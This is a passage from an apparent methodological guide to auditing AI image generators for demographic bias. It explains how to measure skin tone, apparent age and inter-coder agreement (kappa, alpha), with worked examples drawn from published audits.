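$$\mathrm{ITA}=\arctan\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)\times\frac{180}{\pi}.$$

$L^*$ is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and $b^*$ measures how yellow or blue the colour is, with positive values for yellow. Both come from CIELAB, a colour system designed so that equal distances between colours look like roughly equal differences. A higher angle means lighter skin.

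Suppose the cheek of a generated surgeon has $L^*=65$ and $b^*=18$. The individual typology angle, $\arctan((L^*-50)/b^*)$, is then about 40°. A common set of cut-offs calls skin "very light" above 55°, "light" from 41° to 55°, "intermediate" from 28° to 41°, "tan" from 10° to 28°, "brown" from −30° to 10° and "dark" below −30°, so this surgeon's skin is intermediate. Lighting alone can change the category. If the generator draws the same face in a dim operating theatre and $L^*$ falls to 57, the angle drops to 21° and the skin is classed as tan. Under a bright lamp, with $L^*=72$, the angle is 51° and the skin is classed as light.

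Lighting can bias a comparison of skin tone between jobs. If a generator tends to draw miners in dark tunnels and dentists in bright clinics, the miners' skin will measure as darker even if viewers would see no difference. More images wouldn't help, because the error goes in the same direction every time. Generators also often add warm colour grading or cinematic shadows, which have a similar effect.

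Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tried to correct for these effects in 3,200 images from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. The prompts were general ones such as "a person, photorealistic", not occupational prompts, but the method would work for either:

1. Software evened out the contrast and blended the result equally with the original image.
2. It took the brightest background pixels as white and adjusted the colours of the whole image to match.
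3. It marked the skin of the face and left out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips.
4. It sorted the skin pixels into four groups by colour and averaged the largest groups, which reduced the influence of glare and deep shadow.
5. It matched the average to the nearest colour on the Monk scale, the Fitzpatrick scale and a third scale called PERLA.

The second step can fail. For example, if the brightest thing behind the figure is an orange sunset, the correction treats the orange as white and shifts the face towards blue.

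Balestri's results show why an audit might measure both ethnicity and skin tone. A classifier labelled 95.9% of Gemini's people and 96.9% of GPT's as White, so the two generators looked almost identical by ethnicity, but they differed clearly in skin tone. Nearly 90% of GPT's people fell into the two lightest Fitzpatrick types, while Gemini's extended well into types III and IV. For the prompt "a person", Gemini's average skin tone was more than 1.6 steps darker than GPT's on the Monk scale.

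Make-up may explain some of that difference. The classifier labelled 93.7% of the people in Gemini's images as women, compared with 29.4% in GPT's, and Balestri noticed that the women often wore blush or other warm-toned make-up on the skin that the software measured. The men more often appeared in flatter or cooler light. Comparing women with women and men with men would help, though the make-up could still be heavier in one generator's images than in the other's. The typology angle is less sensitive to blush than a full colour match because its formula leaves out the red–green dimension. Blush changes the angle only if it also makes the skin darker or more yellow.

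Balestri describes the aim as separating the rendering from the "underlying pigmentation". That phrase has a clear meaning for a photograph, because an instrument could measure the person's skin, but a generated person has no pigment. The closest equivalent is the skin tone viewers would attribute to the figure after allowing for the light, so human judgement is the natural standard for checking the software.

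Simple pixel methods measure skin tone poorly. Schumann and colleagues tested the method from *DALL-Eval*, which detects skin automatically, averages its colour and picks the nearest step on the Monk scale. On photographs of real people, the skin detection included parts of the background and missed parts of faces, particularly faces with dark skin. The results were still inaccurate when the researchers selected patches of skin by hand. The clustering around steps 5 and 6 in *DALL-Eval* may therefore have come partly from the measurement.

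### How consistently people rate skin tone

Schumann and colleagues also ran the most detailed test of human coders on the Monk scale. They took 1,515 photographs of 19 people, who together covered all ten steps of the scale, in different poses and lighting. They photographed each person within four hours so that the person's skin would not change between pictures. Monk approved a reference rating for each person.

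The researchers first recruited five professional photographers in India and five in the United States. The two groups' ratings differed significantly for 3 of 36 images, which is weak evidence of a regional difference because chance alone would produce about two such results. The groups differed most clearly on a person whom Monk had placed on step 6. The Indian photographers mostly chose steps 3 to 5, and the Americans steps 5 to 7.

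A larger experiment used trained coders in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana, with five people from each country rating every image. Coders within each country were very consistent, as measured by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people depicted (1 means perfect consistency). It ranged from 0.90 to 0.96 for well-lit reference images and from 0.82 to 0.95 for difficult ones. But ratings differed systematically between countries. Both findings also held for 86,809 faces in ordinary photographs from the internet.

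These results are compatible because coders in the same country can agree with each other but use the scale differently from coders elsewhere. Suppose all the coders in one country place 20 of 100 surgeons on step 6, and all the coders in another place the same 20 on step 7. If the audit counts steps 7 to 10 as dark, the two groups' shares of dark-skinned surgeons differ by 20 percentage points, even though the coders within each group agree perfectly.

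Combining ratings from different countries improved agreement with Monk's ratings. The median of all 25 was within one step of his for 18 of the 19 people, although the average distance was still 0.78 steps. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten coders for difficult images, two from each of five regions, and suggest that five are enough when the lighting is good. They also suggest hiring coders from the region where people will use the system, if the auditor knows which region that is. Most audits of generated images use two or three coders, often from one institution.

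Skin tone ratings can correlate highly even when annotators often disagree by a step. For the newer dataset *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators followed a ten-page protocol that told them to ignore race and lighting. Their intraclass correlation was 0.939, but they chose the same Monk step only 38.8% of the time and were within one step of each other 88% of the time. The correlation is high because the dataset includes people with very light to very dark skin, and one step is small compared with that range. In an audit where nearly every figure has light skin, the same one-step disagreements would produce a much lower correlation. An auditor should therefore also report exact and near agreement, and check how many figures would change band if their rating moved by one step.

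Coders' judgements also depend on things other than colour. Schumann and colleagues cite evidence that a person's inferred race and the viewer's politics can affect perceived skin tone. Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, compared ratings on the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales with readings from a colorimeter, an instrument that measures colour directly. They built a new scale from such readings and found that people used it more consistently and accurately. The scale may also help with generated images, but colorimeter readings can't be used to check those ratings because a generated face has no physical skin to measure.

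### Coding ethnicity and skin tone together

Beldagli and colleagues coded both ethnicity and skin tone in their pictures of anaesthesia, pain and intensive care staff. For skin tone, they used the ten-point Massey–Martin scale and merged it into light (1–3), medium (4–7) and dark (8–10). On average across the four generators and ten roles, 68.0% of the people looked Caucasian; 70.7% had light skin, 26.5% medium and 2.9% dark.

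Out of every 100 staff, about 32 were non-Caucasian, and at most 3 of those had dark skin. The other 29 or so had light or medium skin and could have looked East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern or South Asian, among other possibilities, which the two-way ethnicity code cannot distinguish. A reader given only the ethnicity figure could therefore infer moderate diversity and miss how few of the non-Caucasian staff had dark skin. There were also more light-skinned people than Caucasians, so at least 2.7% of the staff were light-skinned and non-Caucasian. A skin tone count alone would have grouped them with the White staff.

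The two measures are less independent than they appear. The same two anaesthesiologists judged both on one form, and their criteria for ethnicity included cultural indicators as well as physical features. A reviewer who judged a figure to be Caucasian may have been more inclined to rate the skin as light, or vice versa. This could partly explain why the totals, 68.0% and 70.7%, were similar. Giving the two tasks to separate groups of coders would prevent one judgement from influencing the other, and showing the skin tone coders only a patch of the face would hide most clues to ethnicity. However, this would also hide the lighting in the rest of the picture, which coders need to see to allow for its effect on skin tone.

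## Apparent age

A living person's chronological age is the time since their birth, which makes it easier to define than their gender or ethnicity. Apparent age is the age viewers judge someone to be, and a model's age estimate is the number software returns for a picture. A surgeon aged 52 might look 47 to most people and get an estimate of 44 from an app.

A surgeon in an AI-generated image has no chronological age. Viewers can still judge how old the surgeon looks, and software can still estimate an age, but the two may differ. *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* (Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers design age-estimation models to infer chronological age. Such a model in effect estimates how old a real person with the generated face would be. An auditor who uses this estimate as an apparent age has to check that viewers would give a similar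 one.

The lack of a true age also limits which errors an auditor can measure. For a photograph of a real person, let $c$ be the chronological age, $a_i$ the estimate of viewer $i$, $n$ the number of viewers and $\bar{a}$ their average estimate, which is the apparent age. Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues distinguish three quantities:

$$\text{bias}=\bar{a}-c,\qquad \text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|a_i-c\right|,\qquad \text{MAE-U}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|a_i-\bar{a}\right|.$$

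The mean absolute error (MAE) is the usual measure of how accurately viewers guess age. MAE-U measures how far viewers' guesses are from their average guess, rather than from the true age, $c$. It is the only one of the three measures that an auditor can calculate for a generated face, because the other two require $c$. A low MAE-U means that viewers agree about how old the figure looks.

### Coding in years and in bands

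Suppose five coders judge a generated surgeon to be 34, 38, 39, 41 and 48. The average is 40 and the MAE-U is 3.6 years. If their estimates for another surgeon are 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42, the average is the same but the MAE-U is 1.2 years. An audit that published only averages would hide this difference. Publishing every estimate would also show when half the coders placed a face in its twenties and the other half in its fifties, which the average and spread together may not show.

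Age bands lose more information. On a form that offers only "40 or under" and "over 40", three coders would put the first surgeon in the younger band and two in the older one. A majority vote would record "40 or under", the same label as for a surgeon who looks 25 to every coder.

People also make many mistakes when sorting faces into age bands, even though choosing a band demands less precision than naming a year. Moyse's *Age Estimation from Faces and Voices* describes a 2006 experiment in which young participants sorted photographs into the bands 18–25, 35–45 and 55–75. They got 83.1% right, although the gaps between the bands left out borderline faces, which most audits have to classify because their bands touch.

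Another option is to use age categories without numeric limits. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023), in *A Friendly Face*, labelled people in images from October 2022 as "younger", "in-between" or "older", turned the labels into numbers and averaged them over three annotators. This works for comparing sets of images with each other, but a label like "younger" can't be matched to the ages in a workforce table. Annotators could also mark an image as having no age information, for example because the figure was blurred or facing away. At least one annotator did so for 4% of DALL·E 2's images, 8% of Midjourney's and 11% of Stable Diffusion's.

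### Ten workers and four sets of bands

Three recent studies grouped ages differently. In *BiasIG*, Luo and colleagues used 0–30, 31–60 and over 60, which they describe as common demographic conventions. In *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025) labelled 9,060 images of patients, covering 29 diseases, as 0–19, 20–60 or over 60, following the World Health Organization and the United Nations. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* split ages at 40 to separate early careers from middle and late ones.

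In a hypothetical set of ten generated workers, the five women have apparent ages of 24, 33, 36, 38 and 58, and the five men 27, 29, 42, 47 and 66. The last row of the table uses limits that match US labour statistics.

| Bands | All ten | Women | Men | Likely headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30, 31–60, over 60 (Luo and colleagues) | 3, 6, 1 | 1, 4, 0 | 2, 2, 1 | Most workers look middle-aged; men look young more often than women |
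| 0–19, 20–60, over 60 (Wiegand and colleagues) | 0, 9, 1 | 0, 5, 0 | 0, 4, 1 | Nearly all workers look like adults below retirement age |
| Up to 40, over 40 (hospital leadership) | 6, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 3 | Most workers look early in their careers; women look young more often than men |
| Under 35, 35–54, 55 and over | 4, 4, 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | Women and men have the same age distribution |

Every row uses the same pictures and coders' judgements, but the difference between women and men reverses between the first and third rows and disappears in the fourth. The women's average age is 37.8 years and the men's is 42.2. Ten workers are far too few for a real audit, but a larger sample wouldn't remove the effect, because it depends on where the ages lie relative to the limits.

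With an age limit, a small error in judging age can also change a person's category. The share judged to be 40 or younger was 60%, but it would have been 50% if the coders had judged everyone three years older and 70% if they had judged everyone three years younger.

The limits of age groups also need exact definitions. The hospital-leadership study defines its younger group as 40 or under in the methods but as under 40 in the results. This group contains 48.5% of the executives from DALL·E 3, 21.3% from Midjourney and 27.0% from Imagen 3. A figure judged to be exactly 40 could belong to either group, and there may be many such figures because people tend to guess round numbers.

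### Bands for people at work

Wiegand and colleagues had good reason to use an age band for children, since some of the diseases in their study mainly affect children. In an audit of occupations, that band would be almost empty and the next one would hold nearly everyone. The audit would give the same result whether a generator drew every accountant as 25 or as 55.

Age bands for workers should also match those in the workforce data. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which Luo and colleagues use as their reference for occupations, publishes the ages of workers in each occupation as 16–19, 20–24, 25–34, 35–44, 45–54, 55–64, and 65 and over. Limits at 30 and 60 each split one of these bands. Suppose 24% of an occupation's workers are between 25 and 34. If their ages are evenly spread, about 14% of the occupation's workers are aged 25 to 30, but the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 24%.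 An auditor who splits at 35 and 55 doesn't need to assume an even spread.

Ten-year bands may be too narrow for coders to apply reliably. People misjudge the age of real faces by about six years on average, so coders will put many figures in a neighbouring band. Merging bands, as in the last row of the table, reduces this problem and keeps the band limits comparable with those in the workforce data. If coders estimate ages in years, the auditor can try both the ten-year and the merged bands.

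### How people misjudge age

The most detailed evidence on human errors in judging age comes from photographs of real people. In *Let Me Guess How Old You Are*, Voelkle, Ebner and colleagues (2012) photographed 171 people with six facial expressions each. Everyone wore the same grey shirt and no make-up, jewellery or glasses. Then 154 young, middle-aged and older adults in Germany estimated their ages on a scale from 0 to 100, which produced about 135,000 estimates.

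Viewers overestimated the ages of young faces and underestimated those of older ones. This is what one would expect if people who are unsure drift towards the middle of the range. The size of the bias also depended on the sex of the person in the photograph:

| Age of the person photographed | Bias for men (years) | Bias for women (years) | How much younger women looked, relative to men |
|---|---|---|---|
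| 19–31 | +4.1 | +3.4 | 0.7 |
| 39–55 | +1.4 | −2.2 | 3.6 |
| 69–80 | −3.5 | −6.7 | 3.1 |

Estimates also varied with the viewer's age. Young viewers underestimated ages by 1.7 years on average, and older viewers overestimated them by 0.9. The mean absolute error was 5.9 years for young viewers and 6.8 for older ones. Young viewers were most accurate with faces of their own age group, while older viewers were about equally inaccurate with all age groups. Students coding images for an audit could therefore judge the depicted workers to be two to three years younger, on average, than retired people would.

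All the viewers and the people photographed were White, so the exact figures may not apply to other groups. But viewers also slightly overestimated the ages of young faces in the *Tsinghua facial expression database*, a collection of photographs of Chinese people.

Researchers disagree about whether smiling makes people look younger or older. In the experiment by Voelkle and colleagues, happy faces looked younger than faces with other expressions. Ganel, Sofer and Goodale (2022), in *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated*, found the opposite for young faces, which looked 1.1 years older when they smiled. They attribute this to wrinkles around the eyes. The study designs could explain the conflict. Voelkle and colleagues showed viewers the same person with every expression, whereas the 30 students in the later study saw each person only once, either smiling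 or neutral. Viewers who see both versions may notice the smile and apply a belief that smiling makes people look younger. In earlier experiments that Ganel, Sofer and Goodale cite, participants thought they had rated smiling faces as younger even when they had rated them as older. Showing each person once seems closer to an audit, in which a coder normally sees each generated figure once.

### How software misjudges age

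Ganel, Sofer and Goodale tested 21 age-estimation products, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, on the same photographs of 240 people, each photographed once with a neutral expression and once smiling. The table gives average ages in years.

| People photographed | Real age | Students, neutral | Students, smiling | Software, neutral | Software, smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24.9 | 26.9 | 28.1 | 26.8 | 29.9 |
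| Young men | 25.0 | 26.3 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 28.8 |
| Middle-aged women | 49.8 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| Middle-aged men | 48.4 | 48.8 | 49.9 | 48.0 | 49.1 |
| Older women | 71.3 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 64.7 | 63.4 |
| Older men | 71.5 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 66.4 | 65.2 |

The software made the same kinds of error as the students, but its errors were usually larger. Smiling added 2.4 years to the software's age estimates for young faces, more than twice the effect on the students' estimates. Five of the products never returned an age above 69, so they could not have labelled a generated worker as 70 or older.

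For an auditor of generated images, the gap between the software's age estimates and the students' estimates matters more than the gap between the software's estimates and real age. Older women with neutral faces were 71.3 years old on average. The software's estimates were 6.6 years below their real age but only 3.1 years below the students' estimates, because the students also underestimated the women's ages.

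These products date from 2020–2022, and newer models are better, though unevenly. When Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues tested ten open-source models on the neutral faces, the models on average had a smaller MAE-U than the students for most ages below 70 and a larger one above 70. They also underestimated the ages of older faces more than the students did. The best model, MiVOLO v2, had a bias of less than two years in every age group. DeepFace, a free software library, underestimated the ages of people between 60 and 79 by 21 years on average. An auditor who used it might wrongly conclude that a generator never shows workers near retirement.

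The largest tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs companies' algorithms on about eleven million official photographs, including visa pictures and police mugshots. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy depends strongly on the algorithm, the person's sex, age and region of birth, and the quality of the image, and that no algorithm was best for everyone. In their August 2025 results, one algorithm had a mean absolute error of 2.8 years on mugshots of people aged 18 to 24 but 10.5 years on visa photographs of people the same age. The error measured on one kind of photograph is therefore a poor guide to the error on generated pictures with dramatic lighting.

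NIST's results by group have improved since then. In the February 2026 update, an algorithm from the company ROC had the lowest mean absolute errors of all submissions for South Asian women (2.5 years), West African women (2.9) and West African men (2.5), according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. The 15 May update showed smaller gaps between demographic groups among the newest algorithms, the same trade publication reported in *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

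These numbers are only partly useful for an audit. NIST uses six regions of birth (two in Africa, three in Asia, and Eastern Europe) as a stand-in for ethnicity, which leaves out Latin America and Western Europe. Mean absolute error also doesn't show whether the software overestimates or underestimates age, so the figures of 2.9 years for West African women and 2.5 for men could mean that it makes women look older than men, younger, or neither. An auditor comparing women with men should instead use the raw errors, which Hanaoka and colleagues tabulate for each algorithm and group.

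### Errors that can imitate an age gap between women and men

Some audits report that image generators depict women as younger than men, as Wiegand and colleagues found for patients. Several of the errors above could create or hide such a gap.

The most important pitfall arises when an auditor compares apparent ages with the chronological ages of real workers. In an occupation where the ages of women and men are both evenly spread from 25 to 65, each year of age contains 2.5% of the workers of each gender. Suppose a generator draws these workers just as photographs would show them. If women look 3.6 years younger than men of the same age, as middle-aged women did to the viewers in Germany, the share who look under 45 will be 9 percentage points higher among the women. The auditor would report that the generator makes women younger, although it had copied the workforce accurately. For a fairer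 comparison, the same coders would also judge photographs of real workers whose ages are known.

If the auditor only wants to know what viewers see, those 3.6 years are not an error, because the women in the pictures do look younger.

Smiles can bias age estimates in the other direction. Suppose a generator draws young women smiling and young men with neutral faces. For real people of about 25 with those expressions, the software in the 2022 comparison would have returned 29.9 for the women and 27.2 for the men. That gap of almost three years could cancel out a real tendency to draw women younger. With human coders, the effect of a smile may depend on the figure's age. Ganel and Goodale (2021), in *The effect of smiling on the perceived age*, found that smiling made young men and women look older, but in middle age it had this effect only on men. In *Be Happy Not Sad for Your Youth*, viewers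 judged sad faces "old" more often than neutral ones at every age from 30 to 55. An auditor can record expression as a separate code and compare smiling women with smiling men.

The way coders divide and order the images can also create an age gap. In the German experiment, female viewers overestimated men's ages by 1.1 years and male viewers by 0.2, while both underestimated women's by 1.8. Estimates also rose by about 0.07 years per session, over an average of eleven sessions. If coders label all the nurses first and all the executives last, this drift will make the executives look slightly older. Showing the images in random order and giving every coder the same mix of women and men prevents both problems.

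Women in generated pictures can look older than men. *Creating and validating photorealistic AI-generated facial expression stimuli for emotion research* (2026) reports ratings of synthetic people who were meant to look about 30. The women looked 34.3 on average and the men 31.9. Happy people looked 3.0 years younger than neutral ones, and people with a higher weight looked 7.3 years older than thin people. With real photographs, researchers can keep the same person and change only the expression. A generator may also make a person younger when it makes them happy, so the age difference between happy and neutral people could come from the pictures as well as from how viewers perceive them.

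The effect of weight on apparent age is three times the size of the difference between women and men. If a generator draws male executives as heavier than female ones, body shape may partly explain why the men look older.

### Grey hair, suits and offices

Coders may use clues about the job when they judge age. A coder who sees a dark suit and a corner office may infer that the figure is a chief executive and guess 55 because chief executives are usually about that age. The measured age gap between executives and other workers would then partly reflect the coder's beliefs. Software can learn the same association from its training images. Two of the ten models that Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues tested, both versions of MiVOLO, analyse the body as well as the face, so clothing could affect their estimates.

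Grey hair is harder to classify because it is a sign of age that also fits a stereotype about judges. A generator that gives every judge grey hair has made the judges look older, so the stereotype alone does not justify removing grey hair from the picture. A suit is different because people of any working age wear one.

The experiments on real faces say little about this problem because Voelkle and colleagues removed such clues on purpose. Auditors can test for it by cropping:

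1. One group of coders estimates ages in years from the full pictures.
2. A separate group estimates them from the same pictures cropped to the face and hair, with a plain background. Using different people prevents memories of the full pictures from influencing the second set of estimates.
3. Neither group sees the prompt or a file name that reveals the job.
4. The auditor subtracts the cropped estimate from the full one for each picture, then averages the differences by occupation and by gender.

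Suppose executives look 52 in the full pictures and 48 in the cropped ones, while cleaners look 41 in both. The gap between the jobs shrinks from 11 years to 7, so about 4 years came from something outside the face. If cropping had made everyone look two years younger, the gap would have stayed at 11 years and the comparison between jobs would still hold. The auditor should make the same calculation for women and men, since a generator may show them in different clothes or settings even in the same job.

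To find out which clue affects apparent age, the auditor can hide the background but leave the clothing visible. A stricter test is to edit the same generated face into several pictures, for instance one with a suit and one with overalls, and show each version to different coders. Any difference in apparent age then comes from the clothes.

Cropping also hides legitimate signs of age, such as hands, neck and posture, which might make the estimates less reliable. *Smiling makes you look older, even when you wear a mask* offers some reassurance. Some participants judged full faces and others judged faces in medical masks, and covering the lower half of the face changed the mean absolute error by less than a year for every combination of age group, sex and expression. But a similar mean absolute error doesn't rule out a change in the direction of the errors, so an auditor who crops should compare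 the signed difference as well as the spread.

A study of what the public learns from the pictures should code them in full, but age estimates from cropped pictures are better evidence about the faces that the generator draws. The hospital-leadership study partly avoided the problem by requesting "a photo of the face of" each executive. This wording leaves less room for an office, although the generator may still add a collar and tie.

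## Agreement between human coders

Audits with human coders usually have at least two people label each picture independently, then report how often the labels match. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* reports both the agreement scores and the number of disputes. In October 2024, its researchers requested 100 pictures of each of four hospital leaders (chief executive, medical, financial and nursing officers) from each of DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.0 and Imagen 3. Two reviewers gave each of the 1,200 pictures a gender, one of two age bands and one of seven ethnicity labels. A third researcher compared their spreadsheets, and the team settled every dispute by consensus.

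### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of pictures to which both coders gave the same label. For age it was 81.2%, or 974 of the 1,200. But with only two age bands, coders who never looked at the pictures would also match quite often. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. To find $p_e$, one multiplies the two coders' shares for each label and adds the products. If two coders each label 24 of 100 surgeons as women at random, they will agree on about $0.24^2+0.76^2$, or 64%, of the pictures. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

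| Label | Pictures in dispute | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1 | 99.9% | 57% | 0.998 |
| Ethnicity | 176 | 85.3% | 56% | 0.670 |
| Age | 226 | 81.2% | 52% | 0.605 |

The study doesn't publish chance agreement, but for age and ethnicity it follows from the other columns. Rearranging the formula for age gives $p_e=(0.812-0.605)/(1-0.605)$, or about 52%. The coders could therefore have beaten chance by at most 48 percentage points, and they beat it by 29. (The gender figure comes from the final shares of men and women, because a rounded kappa so close to 1 is too imprecise for this calculation.)

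The kappa for ethnicity probably measures agreement on a different set of labels from the two used in the results, White and non-White. About 74% of the final labels were White, so two coders using the two labels in those proportions would agree by chance on 61% of the pictures. The table gives 56%, which fits the original seven labels better. An auditor who merges categories should recalculate kappa for the merged ones.

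Researchers often describe kappa values with words such as "moderate", which adds little. The hospital study describes both 0.670 and 0.605 as moderate, but 0.670 is "substantial" on a common scale that uses that word for values from 0.61 to 0.80. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, a guide for veterinary eye specialists, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) warn that such cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

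Disagreements between coders matter most when they could change a finding. The two coders disagreed about the age of 111 of Imagen's 400 executives, or 27.8%. In the final results, 27.0% of Imagen's executives and 21.3% of Midjourney's fell into the younger band, a gap of only 23 pictures. If one coder tended to judge Imagen's executives as younger, the choice of coder could have determined which of these two generators had more executives in that band. If the disagreements went equally in both directions, they would have barely changed the totals. The study doesn't give each coder's totals, so readers can't tell which happened. DALL·E 3's figure of 48.5% is much higher, so its lead is less likely to depend on the choice of coder.

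### When nearly every figure gets the same label

Kappa can be low even when coders rarely disagree. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (Flathers, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 videos that OpenAI's Sora 2 generated in November 2025 from the one-word prompt "Depression". The coding problem is the same as for occupational prompts. Two of the researchers labelled the people in every video, using ten-year bands for most ages.

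| Label | Observed agreement | Chance agreement (calculated) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 89% | 82% | 0.38 |
| Ethnicity | 68% | 32% | 0.53 |

About 88% of the figures looked 20 to 30 years old, so the coders would have agreed on the age of about 82% of the figures by chance. They disagreed on 11%, which is more than half of the 18% disagreement expected by chance. They disagreed about ethnicity almost three times as often, but chance agreement was much lower because they spread their labels over more categories.

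Flathers and colleagues dropped ethnicity as unreliable and kept age, although age had the lower kappa. Keeping age makes sense for their claim that most figures looked 20 to 30. The two coders disagreed on 11% of the age labels, so their shares for that band can differ by at most 11 points. But those disagreements could involve most of the few figures outside the band, so the data couldn't support a claim about older people.

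In an example from Kowalska and colleagues, two examiners looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those dogs were passes and one was a fail. When the researchers changed the data to 27 agreed passes and 26 agreed fails, with the same seven disputes, kappa rose to 0.77. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that this distortion becomes evident once one label covers more than about 60% of cases, which is common in pictures of occupations.

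A low kappa can also mean that coders often disagree. In *Beyond the stereotypes*, Gisselbaek, Minsart and colleagues (2024) had three reviewers label pictures of anaesthesiologists from January 2024. For heads of department generated by DALL·E 2, kappa was 0.13 for race and 0.04 for age. But 96% of the race labels were White, so with a kappa of 0.13 two reviewers would still have agreed on about 93% of the pictures. The age labels were mostly split between 40–60 (41%) and over 60 (57%), so a kappa of 0.04 means two reviewers would have agreed on only about 52% of the pictures, little better than chance.

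Statisticians have proposed several alternatives to kappa for lopsided data. For two labels, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa is $2p_o-1$, which gives 0.77 for the dogs. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives about 0.86. For the hospital leaders' ages, the adjusted kappa is 0.62, close to the ordinary 0.605, so lopsided labels don't explain the weak agreement.

These alternatives count agreement on the many easy cases, which can hide disagreement on the rare label. Kowalska and colleagues therefore also calculate agreement for each label separately, as twice the number of cases in which both examiners used the label, divided by the total number of times either used it. For the dogs, this was 94% for a pass and 22% for a fail. An auditor who wants to know whether a generator ever produces images of Black surgeons needs this figure for the label "Black", because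 high agreement on "White" does not show that coders agree on "Black".

### Ordered ages and larger panels

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. If one coder puts a worker in the band under 35, it makes no difference whether the other chooses 35–54 or 55 and over. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

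Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of pictures that one coder puts in band $i$ and the other in band $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty. A simple penalty is 0 for the same band, 1 for neighbouring bands and 2 for bands two steps apart.

In an invented example, two teams of two coders sort the same 100 workers into three age bands. Each coder puts 40 workers in the first band, 40 in the second and 20 in the third. Within each team, the two coders agree on 70 workers.

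| Team | Disputes between neighbouring bands | Disputes between youngest and oldest | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Blue | 20 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Coders on the Blue team sometimes disagree widely, with one judging a worker to be under 35 and another judging the same worker to be 55 or over. Only weighted kappa reflects this. Its value also depends on the penalties. Squaring the distances would raise the Red team's score to 0.73 and lower the Blue team's to 0.46, so auditors should always state which penalties they used.

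Cohen's kappa compares two coders. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* generalises it further, to forms on which a coder can tick more than one category, which would suit a figure who looks both Asian and White. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, works with any number of coders, even if each coder labels only some of the pictures, and with categories, ordered bands or ages in years:

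$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels for the same picture and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole audit regardless of picture. For ages in years, disagreement is usually the squared difference. If age estimates typically differ by 6 years for the same picture and by 15 years across the whole audit, alpha is $1-36/225$, or 0.84.

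Alpha has the same weakness as kappa. If another generator draws nearly everyone as about 30 years old, two estimates picked at random might typically differ by only 8 years. The same coders would then have an alpha of 0.44, even though their estimates for each worker are still 6 years apart. For ages, it helps to report the typical difference between coders in years alongside alpha, because that difference doesn't depend on how much the generated people vary in age.

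### Why agreement was higher for patients

Coders agreed much more about age and ethnicity in the patient pictures that Wiegand and colleagues generated in 2024.

| | Hospital leaders | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Coders | 2, who both labelled every picture | 12, of whom two labelled each picture |
| Age bands | Up to 40, over 40 | 0–19, 20–60, over 60 |
| Ethnicity labels | 7, including "multiracial" and "undetermined" | 6, with neither of these |
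| Kappa for gender or sex | 0.998 | 0.963 |
| Kappa for age | 0.605 | 0.792 |
| Kappa for ethnicity | 0.670 | 0.896 |

The coders may have been better prepared. All twelve practised on a separate set of pictures and discussed their ratings as a group. The hospital study mentions no such practice and suggests training coders in future work.

The categories must also explain part of the difference in agreement. If one coder thinks an executive looks 38 and another thinks 44, they disagree on the hospital form but agree on the patient form, where both choose 20–60. Hospital leaders often look close to 40, so such disagreements were probably common. For ethnicity, coders of the patient pictures had no "multiracial" or "undetermined" option, so they could not record a disagreement about whether a face was too ambiguous to label.

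The pictures were also easier to rate. The 29 diseases included pyloric stenosis, which mainly affects babies, and Alzheimer's disease, so some patients were at opposite ends of the age range. This spread makes ages easier to tell apart and lowers chance agreement. Wiegand and colleagues discarded pictures in which essential parts of the face were cut off or it was unclear which person to rate, but they did not discard faces merely because their ethnicity was ambiguous.

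Sex is the exception. The coders disagreed about it in roughly 1 in 50 pictures, whereas the hospital coders disagreed about gender in 1 in 1,200. This may be because young children's sex is often hard to tell from their faces. Better training can't fully explain the higher agreement on the other two labels, because it should have improved agreement on sex as well.

One could separate these explanations by having both teams code the same sample of pictures from each study, using both forms. Without such a test, a higher kappa in one audit is weak evidence that its coders were more careful.

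### Errors that coders share

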